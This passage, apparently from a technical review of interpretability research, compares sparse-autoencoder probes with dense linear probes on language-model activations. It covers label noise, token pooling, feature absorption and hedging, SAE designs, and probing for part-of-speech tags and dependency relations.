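High scores on the original data could also be misleading. One latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on periods and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and human texts in a space. On three news-topic tasks, a latent with an AUC of about 0.99 appeared to track text length. Dense probes can also rely on such incidental differences. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the dense probe for the ChatGPT task on millions of ordinary tokens, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

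### The one task about grammar

Only one of the 113 tasks, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), concerns grammar directly. It labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent from the widest SAE predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.76 and appeared to fire on ungrammatical text.

Many sentences on which the latent disagreed with the labels looked ungrammatical, including "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the labels were wrong. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences and took the majority answer as the corrected label, which differed from the original for 25% of the sentences. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement when they combined the judgements of several human raters.

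They then trained three classifiers on the original labels: the single latent, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and a dense probe. The three were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels. On the sentences whose labels had changed, the single latent did best and the dense probe did worst.

The earlier blog post took this as a sign that a single latent cannot overfit to wrong labels. That is plausible, but the test is partly circular. When a yes-or-no label has changed, any prediction that disagrees with the original label counts as correct, which favors a classifier that learned the original labels less well. Since overall accuracy was about the same, the single latent must have done worse on the sentences whose labels had not changed. Those are three-quarters of the data, so if it were 30 points better on the changed labels, it would be about 10 points worse on the others.

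The corrected labels are also open to doubt. In the earlier post, Subhash and Josh found that the language models' judgements depended on the prompt, and the prompt they chose asked about punctuation as well as grammar. A sentence without a final period could therefore count as ungrammatical.

The latent may respond to unusual word order. One of the sentences that activated it most strongly was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did". The ending is odd, but CoLA's label of "grammatical" is defensible because English allows a verb phrase to move to the front. As with the passive neuron in Pythia, the latent's category may only partly overlap with the label.

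The dense probe also picked out many mislabelled sentences. The SAE latent made the problem easier to notice because a researcher could look up what the latent responds to.

### Pooling over tokens

An earlier experiment had been more favorable to SAEs. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 note that they describe as preliminary, trained probes to detect harmful requests about biological weapons. They used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text:

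$$\bar z_j = \max_t z_j(t)$$

Max-pooling lets the probe respond to a dangerous phrase in the middle of a long prompt even if the last token carries little information about it. With max-pooling, latents did about as well as the original activations on the artificially generated test sets, or slightly better. The biggest difference was on prompts in other languages and encodings such as base64, where AUC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for the original activations. On prompts written by people, the last token worked better than max-pooling, and the original activations did slightly better than latents.

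Kantamneni and colleagues saw a weakness in that comparison. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled each dimension of the original activations separately for the dense probe. This makes sense for latents, which tend to be zero until something activates them. It makes much less sense for the residual stream, whose axes have no special role in the architecture, so a large positive value need not mean anything.

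A better dense method learns which tokens matter. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, an attention-pooled probe computes

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}$$

The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ acts as an ordinary probe's weights. Because the token weights $\alpha_t$ depend on the activations, the probe as a whole is not linear. On a task about place names in Manhattan, attention pooling raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.87.

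Kantamneni and colleagues compared these methods on a random sample of tasks with $k = 128$:

| SAE probe | Competing methods | Tasks won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled, whichever validates better | Last token or attention-pooled, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

Max-pooling greatly raised the SAE probes' win rate, but the rate fell by more than half, to 8.7%, when the competing probes could also use the whole text. That is still higher than the 2.2% without max-pooling, so some of the benefit may be real.

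These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, the number of tasks in the paper's results table, although the text gives the sample size as 60. In 19 of those 46 tasks, the dense probe at the last token already had an AUC of at least 0.995, so an SAE probe had almost no room to improve on it. A low win rate therefore does not mean that SAE probes were usually much worse.

Bricken and colleagues also found that where latents did worse than the original activations, adding information from the SAE's reconstruction error closed the gap. This suggests that the SAE had lost useful information, at least in those cases.

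They also tried decision trees, which test one coordinate at a time. Trees built on latents beat trees built on the original activations, though both did worse than logistic regression. Like a sparse probe, a tree depends on the choice of coordinates, so we would expect trees to do better on latents if latents provide better coordinates.

### More favorable results and some mixed ones

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reached a more positive conclusion. They used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents. Their tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive movie reviews.

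Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat dense probes trained on the last token. The main exception was movie reviews with little training data, where the last token already held most of the useful information. About 1,000 latents worked best overall, but 10 were enough for competitive results on harassment with the most training data. This is one of the clearest cases of a very sparse probe doing well on a broad label.

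Tillman and Mossing found little benefit from max-pooling the original activations. They did not test an attention-pooled probe, so it is unclear whether the SAE's advantage came from its latents or from access to the whole text. SAE probes trained on English also transferred worse to other languages than dense probes did. This agrees with the "living room" result but not with Bricken and colleagues' result on translated prompts, which may not generalize because they used a single topic and trained their SAEs on extra biology text.

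Gallifant and colleagues also reported a result favorable to SAE probes in 2025, using max-pooling, all the SAE's latents, and activations converted to zeros and ones. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the dense probes in that study read only one token. When they converted pooled activations to zeros and ones in their own tests, the SAE probes did worse.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, compared SAE probes at $k = 1$ with a dense probe on a harder concept, whether a question can be answered from the given information. They used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and about 2,000 training examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions. The best single latents had an accuracy of around 0.8, compared with 0.9 for the dense probe.

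On other datasets, neither kind of probe was reliable. Some of the best latents did well on questions about celebrities, where the dense probe did badly, but they failed on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere. Heindrich and colleagues found other latents that worked well on the other datasets, so selection on SQuAD had missed useful latents in the SAE. A sparse probe trained on one genre of a treebank could have the same problem on another genre.

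Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) included SAE probes with 1,024 latents in their study of spam and dishonesty detection, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Their main finding was that, with only 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all the available negatives worked better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Averaged over the five best probes, keeping all the negatives raised AUC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, but the gain nearly vanished with 50 or more positives. Rare tags such as interjections are similarly imbalanced, so SAE and dense probes for them should probably both be trained on all the available negatives.

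Tyagi and Heimersheim also mention that, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, correcting difference of means for scale improves probes with fewer than 32 latents. The standard results for $k = 16$ may therefore understate what 16 well-chosen latents can do.

### Have newer SAEs improved sparse probes?

If poor SAEs caused the disappointing results, better SAEs should improve them. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs tended to score slightly higher on sparse probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

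Those SAEs came from the team behind SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in December 2024. SAEBench includes sparse probing and combines latent activations across tokens, as Bricken and colleagues did. It also scores SAEs on other properties, such as how well they separate concepts. Subhash and Josh note that newer SAE designs do not consistently do better on most of SAEBench's practical tests.

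Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise summarize the benchmark as showing that a better balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction does not reliably improve its other scores. They also cite Chanin (2026), who found that several benchmark metrics are noisy and sometimes do not reflect whether an SAE has recovered known features.

In many models, a few extremely large values account for most of the variation in the activations, and an SAE uses some of its latents to reproduce them. Delisle and Tan removed the direction in which activations vary most before training the SAE and added it back afterward. This reduced the error in reconstructing the rest of the activation by up to 33.9%.

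It made almost no difference to sparse probing. With 20 latents chosen by mutual information, accuracy averaged over four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. On individual tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.1. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues' partly randomized SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones. A sparse-probing score on broad labels is therefore a weak indicator of an SAE's quality.

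### From whole texts to single words

These labels include no part-of-speech tags or dependency relations, so any conclusion about syntax is an inference. The biggest difference is that a part-of-speech tag describes the token the probe reads. A probe can predict from a headline's last token whether the headline ran on the front page only if the model has gathered clues from the whole headline at that position. For part-of-speech tags, the model doesn't need to carry information across a long text, so both kinds of probe should score higher.

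It also means that max-pooling is of little use for treebank labels, except perhaps when a word consists of several tokens, because pooling over the sentence would mix the labeled word with its neighbors. The closest match to a treebank task is therefore the single-token comparison, in which SAE probes won only 2.2% of the time.

The amount of data also matters. GUM contains roughly 43,000 nouns, far more than the 1,024 examples in the largest training sets of Kantamneni and colleagues. A dense noun probe would overfit little, so there is little reason to expect a negative gap. Rare tags are more like the scarce and unbalanced conditions, where a sparse probe could in principle have an advantage, but SAE probes had no advantage on average in those conditions either.

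The 21 tasks about specific phrases, such as "living room" and "social security", may be the best guide to closed word classes. They depend on few words, and a single latent can solve some of them almost perfectly. Subhash and Josh also found that SAE probes tended to do better relative to dense probes when a single latent could do the task. If this holds for syntax, the gap between SAE and dense probes at small $k$ should be narrower for coordinating conjunctions than for adjectives, which have many more forms.

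The sizes of the gaps are hard to compare because Kantamneni and colleagues report AUC, while the gap of 0.06 to 0.08 for part-of-speech tags is in macro F1. The two metrics can differ widely for rare tags.

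## Why do a few latents fall short of the dense probe?

Dense probes usually score higher than probes on a few latents. Both the SAE and the way a researcher trains the probe can widen this gap, even when the model encodes the label in a single direction, so the size of the gap is not a reliable measure of how widely the model spreads the label.

### Three differences inside the gap

A probe on all the latents separates the SAE's losses from the cost of limiting $k$. One more probe, trained on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$, makes the split finer. If $S_{rec}$ is its score, then

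$$G(k) = (S_{dense} - S_{rec}) + (S_{rec} - S_{all}) + (S_{all} - S_k)$$

Call these the reconstruction term, the fitting term and the sparsity term.

The reconstruction term is the drop in score when the SAE's copy replaces the original activation. The SAE may have no direction for the missing information, or its encoder may compute a poor code. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an encoder shared by all inputs can do worse than searching for the best code for each input separately.

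The fitting term should be zero or negative in ideal conditions. A probe on the reconstruction with weights $w$ and constant $c$ computes

$$w \cdot \hat h + c = w \cdot (b + Dz) + c = (D^{\top}w) \cdot z + (w \cdot b + c)$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the latents, with weights $D^{\top}w$. So every linear probe on the reconstruction has an exact equivalent on the full set of latents. If the probe trained on all latents still scores lower than the one on the reconstruction, the cause must be a penalty on the weights or too few training examples for so many inputs, since the latents have not lost any further information.

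A penalty can matter a good deal. The SAE that Bondielli and colleagues used has 32 latents for every dimension of the residual stream. If its directions were random unit vectors, the absolute values in $D^{\top}w$ would typically sum to about 32 times those in $w$. An L1 penalty would push the probe towards weights with a smaller sum, which may fit less well. The fitting term can also be negative, because a probe with 131,072 free weights can compute many functions of the latents that no probe on a 4,096-dimensional reconstruction can.

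Only the sparsity term reflects how many latents share the label, and it also includes any mistakes in choosing them. Suppose the dense probe has an F1 of 0.95, the probe on the reconstruction 0.91, the probe on all latents 0.92 and a probe on 16 latents 0.85. The total gap is then 0.10, with 0.04 from reconstruction, −0.01 from fitting and 0.07 from sparsity. Bondielli and colleagues did not include a probe on the reconstruction among their baselines, so the drop in accuracy from 0.92 for their dense probe to 0.88 for their SAE probe could combine all three terms.

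### A determiner probe without a determiner feature

Even a pure sparsity term can be misleading. Consider a hypothetical SAE with four latents that each fire on one determiner and nothing else. The shares of determiner tokens below are invented. Precision is always 1, so F1 is $2R/(1+R)$, where $R$ is recall.

| k | Latent added | Share of determiner tokens | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the" | 60% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
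| 2 | "a" | 25% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 3 | "this" | 10% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 4 | "these" | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The SAE has no latent for determiners in general. The curve reflects only how common each word is, although it looks as if the model represents the category in a few places, mostly in one latent. With ten equally common words instead of four of unequal frequency, F1 would be 0.18 with one latent and 0.57 with four.

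An SAE could also produce the same curve if it had a general determiner latent that fires on every determiner except "a", "this" and "these", which have their own latents. If the general latent covers 60% of determiner tokens and the other shares stay the same, F1 is again 0.75, 0.92, 0.97 and 1.00. Testing on determiners left out of the training data would distinguish the two SAEs. The general latent would still fire on "every" or "each", while the other SAE's four word-specific latents would miss both.

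The curve alone cannot identify the cause of a gap, because at least seven causes can make F1 rise over the first few units. Each cause needs a different test.

| Cause | What happens | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Each unit takes part in representing many unrelated features | The units fire together on the label, and their other activations have no common theme |
| Union of narrower features | The model represents several kinds of case separately | The units fire on separate tokens |
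| Intersection of features | The label is the overlap of broader categories | The units fire together, and each one's other activations form a recognizable category |
| Splitting | A wide SAE divides one broad feature among several latents | The latents fire on separate tokens, but a narrower SAE has one latent for all of them |
| Absorption | A general latent stops firing where a more specific one fires | On the missed tokens, the specific latent adds the general feature's direction to the reconstruction |
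| Hedging | A latent mixes the label with a correlated feature | The latent's direction changes when the SAE gains more latents |
| Poor selection | The rule overlooks better units | Another rule, or a test of every unit at k = 1, gives a higher score |

The narrower SAE is an imperfect test for splitting. It may have one latent for determiners because the model has one determiner feature, or because it has too few latents to represent several real features separately.

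### Superposition or composition?

Gurnee and colleagues discuss the first three causes as they apply to neurons. When one neuron predicts a label badly but several together predict it well, superposition is an obvious explanation, as with the neurons whose sum identified "social security". The label could also be a union or intersection of other features.

Gurnee and colleagues give a feature for athletes as an example of a possible union of narrower features. A model might have one neuron for soccer players and another for baseball players, in which case only one of them should fire on each athlete, whereas neurons in superposition should fire together. The researchers found neurons for particular sports, but looking at the average activation on each token in the vocabulary changed the interpretation. Most of these neurons responded to anything connected with their sport, and the hockey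 neuron appeared to respond to Canada.

Checking whether neurons fire together does not distinguish superposition from an intersection of features. A model could represent living female soccer players with three neurons, one for living people, one for women and one for soccer. All three would fire on every such player, as neurons in superposition do, and a probe would do well on all three but badly on any one.

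Plural nouns are a simple grammatical example. Suppose one latent fires on all nouns and another on all plural words, including "these" and "are". In a sample with 200 nouns, 50 of them plural, and 50 plural words that aren't nouns, the plural latent alone has an F1 of 0.67 and the noun latent alone has 0.40. Together they identify plural nouns perfectly, because both fire on a word only when it is a plural noun. Both latents are easy to interpret, and the model doesn't need a separate latent for plural nouns.

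The weights of the MLP layer provide some independent evidence about superposition. In an idealized model of how a layer could pack many two-word phrases into a few neurons, Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons need large input weights and large negative biases. In Pythia, this pattern was much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the layers. A label that needs several neurons in those early layers is therefore more likely to be in superposition than one that needs several in a later layer, but we can't tell from this pattern whether any particular label is.

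SAEs are meant to undo superposition but may do so only partly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites evidence that a small mixture of more basic "meta-latents" can often approximate a single latent.

In the coverage counts for part-of-speech tags from Bondielli and colleagues, the group for determiners has 11 latents and the group for adjectives has 81. These sizes suggest a union, splitting or absorption, because coverage grows only when a new latent fires on tokens that the earlier ones missed. In superposition or an intersection, several latents would all fire on most of the class, so one of them would already cover most of it. The counts are only a clue, because some latents in each group may add almost nothing.

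### When does a category split?

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting in terms of the inputs on which latents fire. If a broad latent in a small SAE fires on the set $\theta$, and narrower latents in a larger SAE fire on $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$, then splitting means that

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \cdots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_i \cap \theta_j \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } i \ne j$$

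*Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. This problem tends to be worse in larger SAEs, so a probe on a larger SAE may need more latents for the same tag.

*A is for Absorption* uses sparse probes to detect splitting, and counts another latent as part of a split if adding it to the probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. In one SAE, adding a second latent to the probe for tokens that start with "L" raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent raised it by less than 0.01. One of the first two latents fired on tokens with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens with a capital "L". For the letter "N", adding latents hardly changed F1.

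The rule worked well on these letters, and thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 gave similar results, but it is less clear-cut for words with uneven frequencies. In the determiner example, adding the latent for "a" to the one for "the" raises F1 by 0.17, adding "this" raises it by another 0.06, and adding "these" by 0.026. The rule would count the first three as a split and leave out "these", even though all four latents have the same kind of function. It also does not show whether the SAE split a single feature or the model had separate ones all along.

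### How absorption creates gaps in a latent

Absorption is harder to notice than plain splitting, in which each latent fires where its description suggests. In an example from *Tree SAE*, a latent for female names may fire on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own latent.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. *A is for Absorption* proves it for a simplified SAE without biases, and the argument is easy to follow with determiners. Let $f_1$ be the model's direction for determiners and $f_2$ its direction for the word "the", and let both have length 1 and be perpendicular. The activation is $f_1 + f_2$ at "the" and $f_1$ at any other determiner. Now consider two latents whose weights depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

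$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot h\big), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot h), \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At "the", $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, so the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. But the two latents add up to $2 - \delta$ at "the", so the average L1 penalty is

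$$p_{the}(2 - \delta) + p_{other}$$

where $p_{the}$ and $p_{other}$ are the shares of tokens that are "the" and other determiners. If these shares are 4.8% and 3.2%, the penalty falls from 0.128 without absorption to 0.080 with full absorption. At $\delta = 1$, the general latent does not fire on "the" at all, and the latent for "the" carries both directions.

(The proof lets $d_2$ grow longer as $\delta$ increases, while many SAEs keep every direction at length 1. In that case $z_2$ has to rise to about 1.41 at full absorption. The total at "the" still falls from 2 to 1.41, so the incentive remains.)

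In this example, the determiner feature is perfectly localized. One direction separates determiners from all other tokens, so a dense probe can use it and make no mistakes. But after full absorption, the general latent covers only 40% of determiners, and the best single latent is the one for "the", with an F1 of 0.75. The gap of 0.25 in F1 at $k = 1$ comes entirely from the SAE.

The proof covers only one family of possible SAEs, so it doesn't establish that training will find such a solution. Small experiments in the same paper suggest that training can find one. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, absorption appeared. It also appeared in a variant of the TopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty but limits how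 many latents can be active, because using fewer latents for one feature leaves more for the others.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 alongside the specific feature, and not at all when the general feature was weaker. In another experiment, the specific feature appeared without the general one in 5% of its occurrences, and the general latent fired at 0.67. A word like "that", which is only sometimes a determiner, may have a similar effect. Coverage counts would miss partial absorption because they count a weak activation as firing, but a probe with a single threshold might make errors.

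### First letters in Gemma

First letters are a good test for absorption because every token determines its own first letter. "Starts with S" is a general feature, and each token that starts with "s" is a specific case of it. *A is for Absorption* gave Gemma-2-2B a few example words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and trained a dense probe for each letter on the residual stream at the new word. For each probe, it then found the latent with the most similar encoder direction in every Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

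No SAE matched the dense probe's average F1. In SAEs with very few active latents per token, the best latents tended to have high precision but low recall, while in less sparse SAEs they tended to have high recall but low precision. F1 was highest with around 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best number differed between letters. Choosing latents with a one-latent sparse probe instead gave nearly identical scores in the layers where the researchers compared the two methods, so poor selection was probably not the main cause of the gap.

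One latent in layer 3 appeared to respond to tokens that start with "s" and had an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the dense probe classified that token correctly. A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the dense probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active as the first latent usually is, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

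To test whether this small component mattered, the researchers set the "short" latent to zero. The model's score for "S", relative to the average for the other letters, fell by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the dense probe, the effect almost disappeared. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this is evidence about one latent in one SAE.

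The larger survey used a strict definition of absorption. A token counted as a case if the dense probe classified it correctly, none of the letter's main latents fired, and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. That latent's direction also had to be at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the dense probe's true positives. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They are probably underestimates, since the definition leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together.

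Absorption can explain the low recall of sparse SAEs because it causes missed tokens, but it doesn't cause false alarms, so the low precision of less sparse SAEs needs another explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points out that the rates depend on the dense probe's direction, which is fitted to labels and may differ from the direction the model uses.

Absorption may also affect F1 differently on a treebank. The first-letter data appear to consist of separate vocabulary items, so a latent for "short" barely helps a probe classify other words, and the F1 curve can stay flat even when absorption is common. In a treebank, "the" appears thousands of times in both the training and test data. If its latent has absorbed the determiner feature, adding that latent to the probe recovers all the missed cases of "the" at once. F1 would then jump suddenly, and the rule for splitting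 would wrongly classify the absorption as splitting.

### Hedging in SAEs that are too narrow

Even if wider SAEs have more splitting and absorption, using a narrower one may not solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues found that narrow SAEs have a different fault, which they call hedging. When an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own, it mixes correlated features into one latent.

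The reconstruction error causes this, as a small calculation shows. Take an SAE with one latent, no biases, and the same direction for its encoder and decoder. Let $f_1$ occur alone with probability $p_1$ and together with $f_2$ with probability $p_{12}$, and suppose $f_2$ never occurs alone. If the latent's direction is $f_1\cos\theta + f_2\sin\theta$, the expected squared error is

$$E(\theta) = p_1\sin^2\theta + p_{12}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

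which is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{12}}{p_1}$$

If the features sometimes occur together, the best solution is never a clean latent for $f_1$, which would need $\theta = 0$. With $p_1 = 0.20$ and $p_{12} = 0.05$, the best direction contains 0.24 parts of $f_2$ for each part of $f_1$, and its error is 24% lower than a clean latent's. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE with these probabilities and found a ratio of about one quarter.

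Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. When the two features tended to occur together, the latent again mixed them, though a strong sparsity penalty could prevent this. When they tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly.

A sparse probe likely gets a noisy signal from latents that mix features. If a latent mostly tracks determiners but also picks up some of a correlated feature, its activation will vary for reasons unrelated to the label. The probe may then need extra latents to correct for that variation.

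Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing its training. They also continued training the original SAE on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that part. They measured how much of the change in the old latents' directions lay along the new latents' directions and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

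They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging occurred at every width but was far greater at 4,096 latents and below. In a separate test, they added one latent, which learned to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute common in such links. This is consistent with a narrow feature separating from a broader one.

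So changing the width exchanges one fault for another:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Pressure to reconstruct accurately |
| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |
| Encoder and decoder | Affected differently | Affected alike |

### Part-of-speech probes across SAE designs

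Matryoshka SAEs are meant to learn general and specific features together. Their latents are arranged in nested groups, from the first few latents up to the full set, and each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own. This discourages absorption, because if a general latent in the smallest group stopped firing on "the", that group would have no latent for "the" to compensate, and its reconstruction would get worse. However, the smallest group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging.

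Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two faults by weighting the groups differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\left(\lVert h - \hat h_m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega_m\right)$$

Here $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from group $m$, $\Omega_m$ is its sparsity penalty, and $\beta_m$ is its weight. (Their formula also has a term to prevent latents that never fire.) They used five groups, with 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The largest group had a weight of 1, and each smaller group's weight was the weight of the next larger group times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and a multiplier of 1 gives a standard matryoshka SAE. With a multiplier of 0.75, the smallest group has a weight of $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$.

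They trained ten SAEs for each multiplier on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The tests included single-latent probes for seven Penn Treebank tags, because both faults should affect such broad categories most. The tags were determiners, personal pronouns, coordinating conjunctions, plural nouns, the possessive ending, the word "to", and a combined tag for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. Each probe used the activation at the word's last token.

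A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than either 0 or 1 on sparse probing, splitting and one test of how well latents separate concepts, and it still did well on absorption. The score at $k = 1$ therefore depends on the SAE as well as the language model, as it did in the earlier tests on a small artificial grammar.

The experiment is less informative about the gap between a few latents and the dense probe. Chanin and colleagues show the scores only in plots and do not describe a dense probe for the seven tags. They tested only $k = 1$, so we can't tell whether a better design makes the whole curve steeper. Six of the tags also cover small, closed sets of words, and the seventh covers plural nouns. None covers verbs, adjectives or adverbs, the classes that needed many latents in Bondielli and colleagues' counts.

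Word frequencies may also limit how well balancing works. In an artificial example with three specific features of equal frequency, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group produced an almost perfect SAE. When the frequencies were 2%, 20% and 50%, about as uneven as those of determiners, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left some absorption of the rarest feature and some hedging with the most common one.

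### Do newer designs close the gap?

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested several SAE designs on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each SAE had fewer latents than there were features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best probing scores and the latents that best matched the true features, despite poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly on probing and on matching the true features. A design can thus reduce the reconstruction term of the gap while increasing the sparsity term.

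*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that Matryoshka training reduces "hard" absorption, where the general latent fails to fire, but remains susceptible to a "soft" form that affects how strongly the latent fires. The paper suggests that solving the problem may require rethinking the sparsity constraints in SAE training.

*C²R* (2026) traces both splitting and absorption to the way SAEs apply the sparsity constraint to each example separately, which doesn't reward using the same latent for the same feature in different examples. It adds a training term that favors consistent choices, based on the latents' directions and their activity across a batch. The paper reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. A word class would be a hard test, because the SAE would have to use one latent consistently across hundreds or thousands of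 different words.

Sparse-probing scores, already a weak indicator of an SAE's quality, also miss faults in the decoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that a sparse probe depends only on the encoder, so scrambling the decoder's directions leaves the score unchanged. Two SAEs whose latents fire identically will get the same score even if only one of them has absorbed the determiner direction into its latent for "the". The scores also vary randomly. When the paper compared four SAE designs, scores varied only about two to four times as much between designs as within a design, so a small improvement from one training run is weak evidence that a new design has fixed anything.

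## Can the same comparison be made for dependency relations?

Researchers use "dependency probing" for three tasks. The sentence "Dogs bark and cats sleep" shows how they differ. "Dogs" is the subject (nsubj) of "bark", and "cats" is the subject of "sleep".

| Task | Example | What the probe reads | What k counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | "Dogs" is the subject of something | One word | Units at that word |
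| Labelling | Given "dogs" and "bark", the relation is nsubj | Two words | Units at either word |
| Linking | "Dogs" belongs with "bark", not with "sleep" | Every pair of words in the sentence | Pairs of units, one at each word |

Sparse and dense probes can be compared on naming and labelling dependency relations much as they are on part-of-speech tags, but predicting which words are linked needs a different kind of probe.

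### Naming a relation from one word

Every word has exactly one head, so a researcher can treat its relation to that head as a label on the word, like a part-of-speech tag. Gurnee and colleagues' curves for neurons show results on this task for 29 dependency relations.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, trained a dense probe of this kind on multilingual BERT. For a word with activation $h$, the probe computes

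$$P(\text{relation } r \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Lh)_r$$

where $L$ has one row for each of the 37 relations in Universal Dependencies. On English text, it named the right relation for 86% of words at layer 7, the best layer. A separate map, trained to find links, worked best at layer 6, where it recovered 78% of them.

They then combined the two. The word most likely to be the root starts the tree, the nearest unattached word joins it at each step, and each word keeps the relation predicted from its own activation. Averaged over 13 languages, 67% of words got the right head, and 60% got both the right head and relation. A full parser, which also adjusts multilingual BERT, reached 91% and 88% on the same measures. So a probe can recognize "dogs" as a subject without finding its verb, and a high score on naming relations doesn't mean that the probe has recovered the tree.

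A left-to-right model, unlike BERT, gives a naming probe no information about a head that comes later in the sentence, so researchers should score words with earlier heads separately from those with later heads.

### Labelling a given pair

A labelling probe reads the activations at both words, joined end to end, and gives each relation $r$ the score

$$s_r = u_r \cdot h_{dep} + v_r \cdot h_{head} + c_r$$

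Here $k$ limits the total number of non-zero weights in $u_r$ and $v_r$. Each latent counts as two units, one at the dependent and one at the head, because the probe can give it a different weight in each role. With 131,072 latents, there are 262,144 units to choose from, so specifying 16 of them takes 16 more bits than before.

Reading both words also helps with left-to-right models, since the activation at the later word can reflect the earlier one. But it can also let the probe predict the relation from word classes alone. When a determiner and a noun are linked, for example, the relation is almost always det. A useful baseline is a lookup table that gives the most common relation for each combination of word classes and word order. A sparse probe that does no better than this table may be using only part-of-speech latents.

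### Why a linear probe cannot find links

It is tempting to use the same joined activations for linking and let the probe answer "linked" or "not linked". That cannot work in general. Suppose the probe gives a dependent $i$ and a possible head $j$ the score

$$s(i, j) = u \cdot h_i + v \cdot h_j + c$$

and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. In the example sentence, it should accept "dogs" with "bark" and "cats" with "sleep". It should reject the crossed pairs, "dogs" with "sleep" and "cats" with "bark". But each word contributes the same amount to the score whichever partner it has, so

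$$s(\text{dogs}, \text{bark}) + s(\text{cats}, \text{sleep}) = s(\text{dogs}, \text{sleep}) + s(\text{cats}, \text{bark})$$

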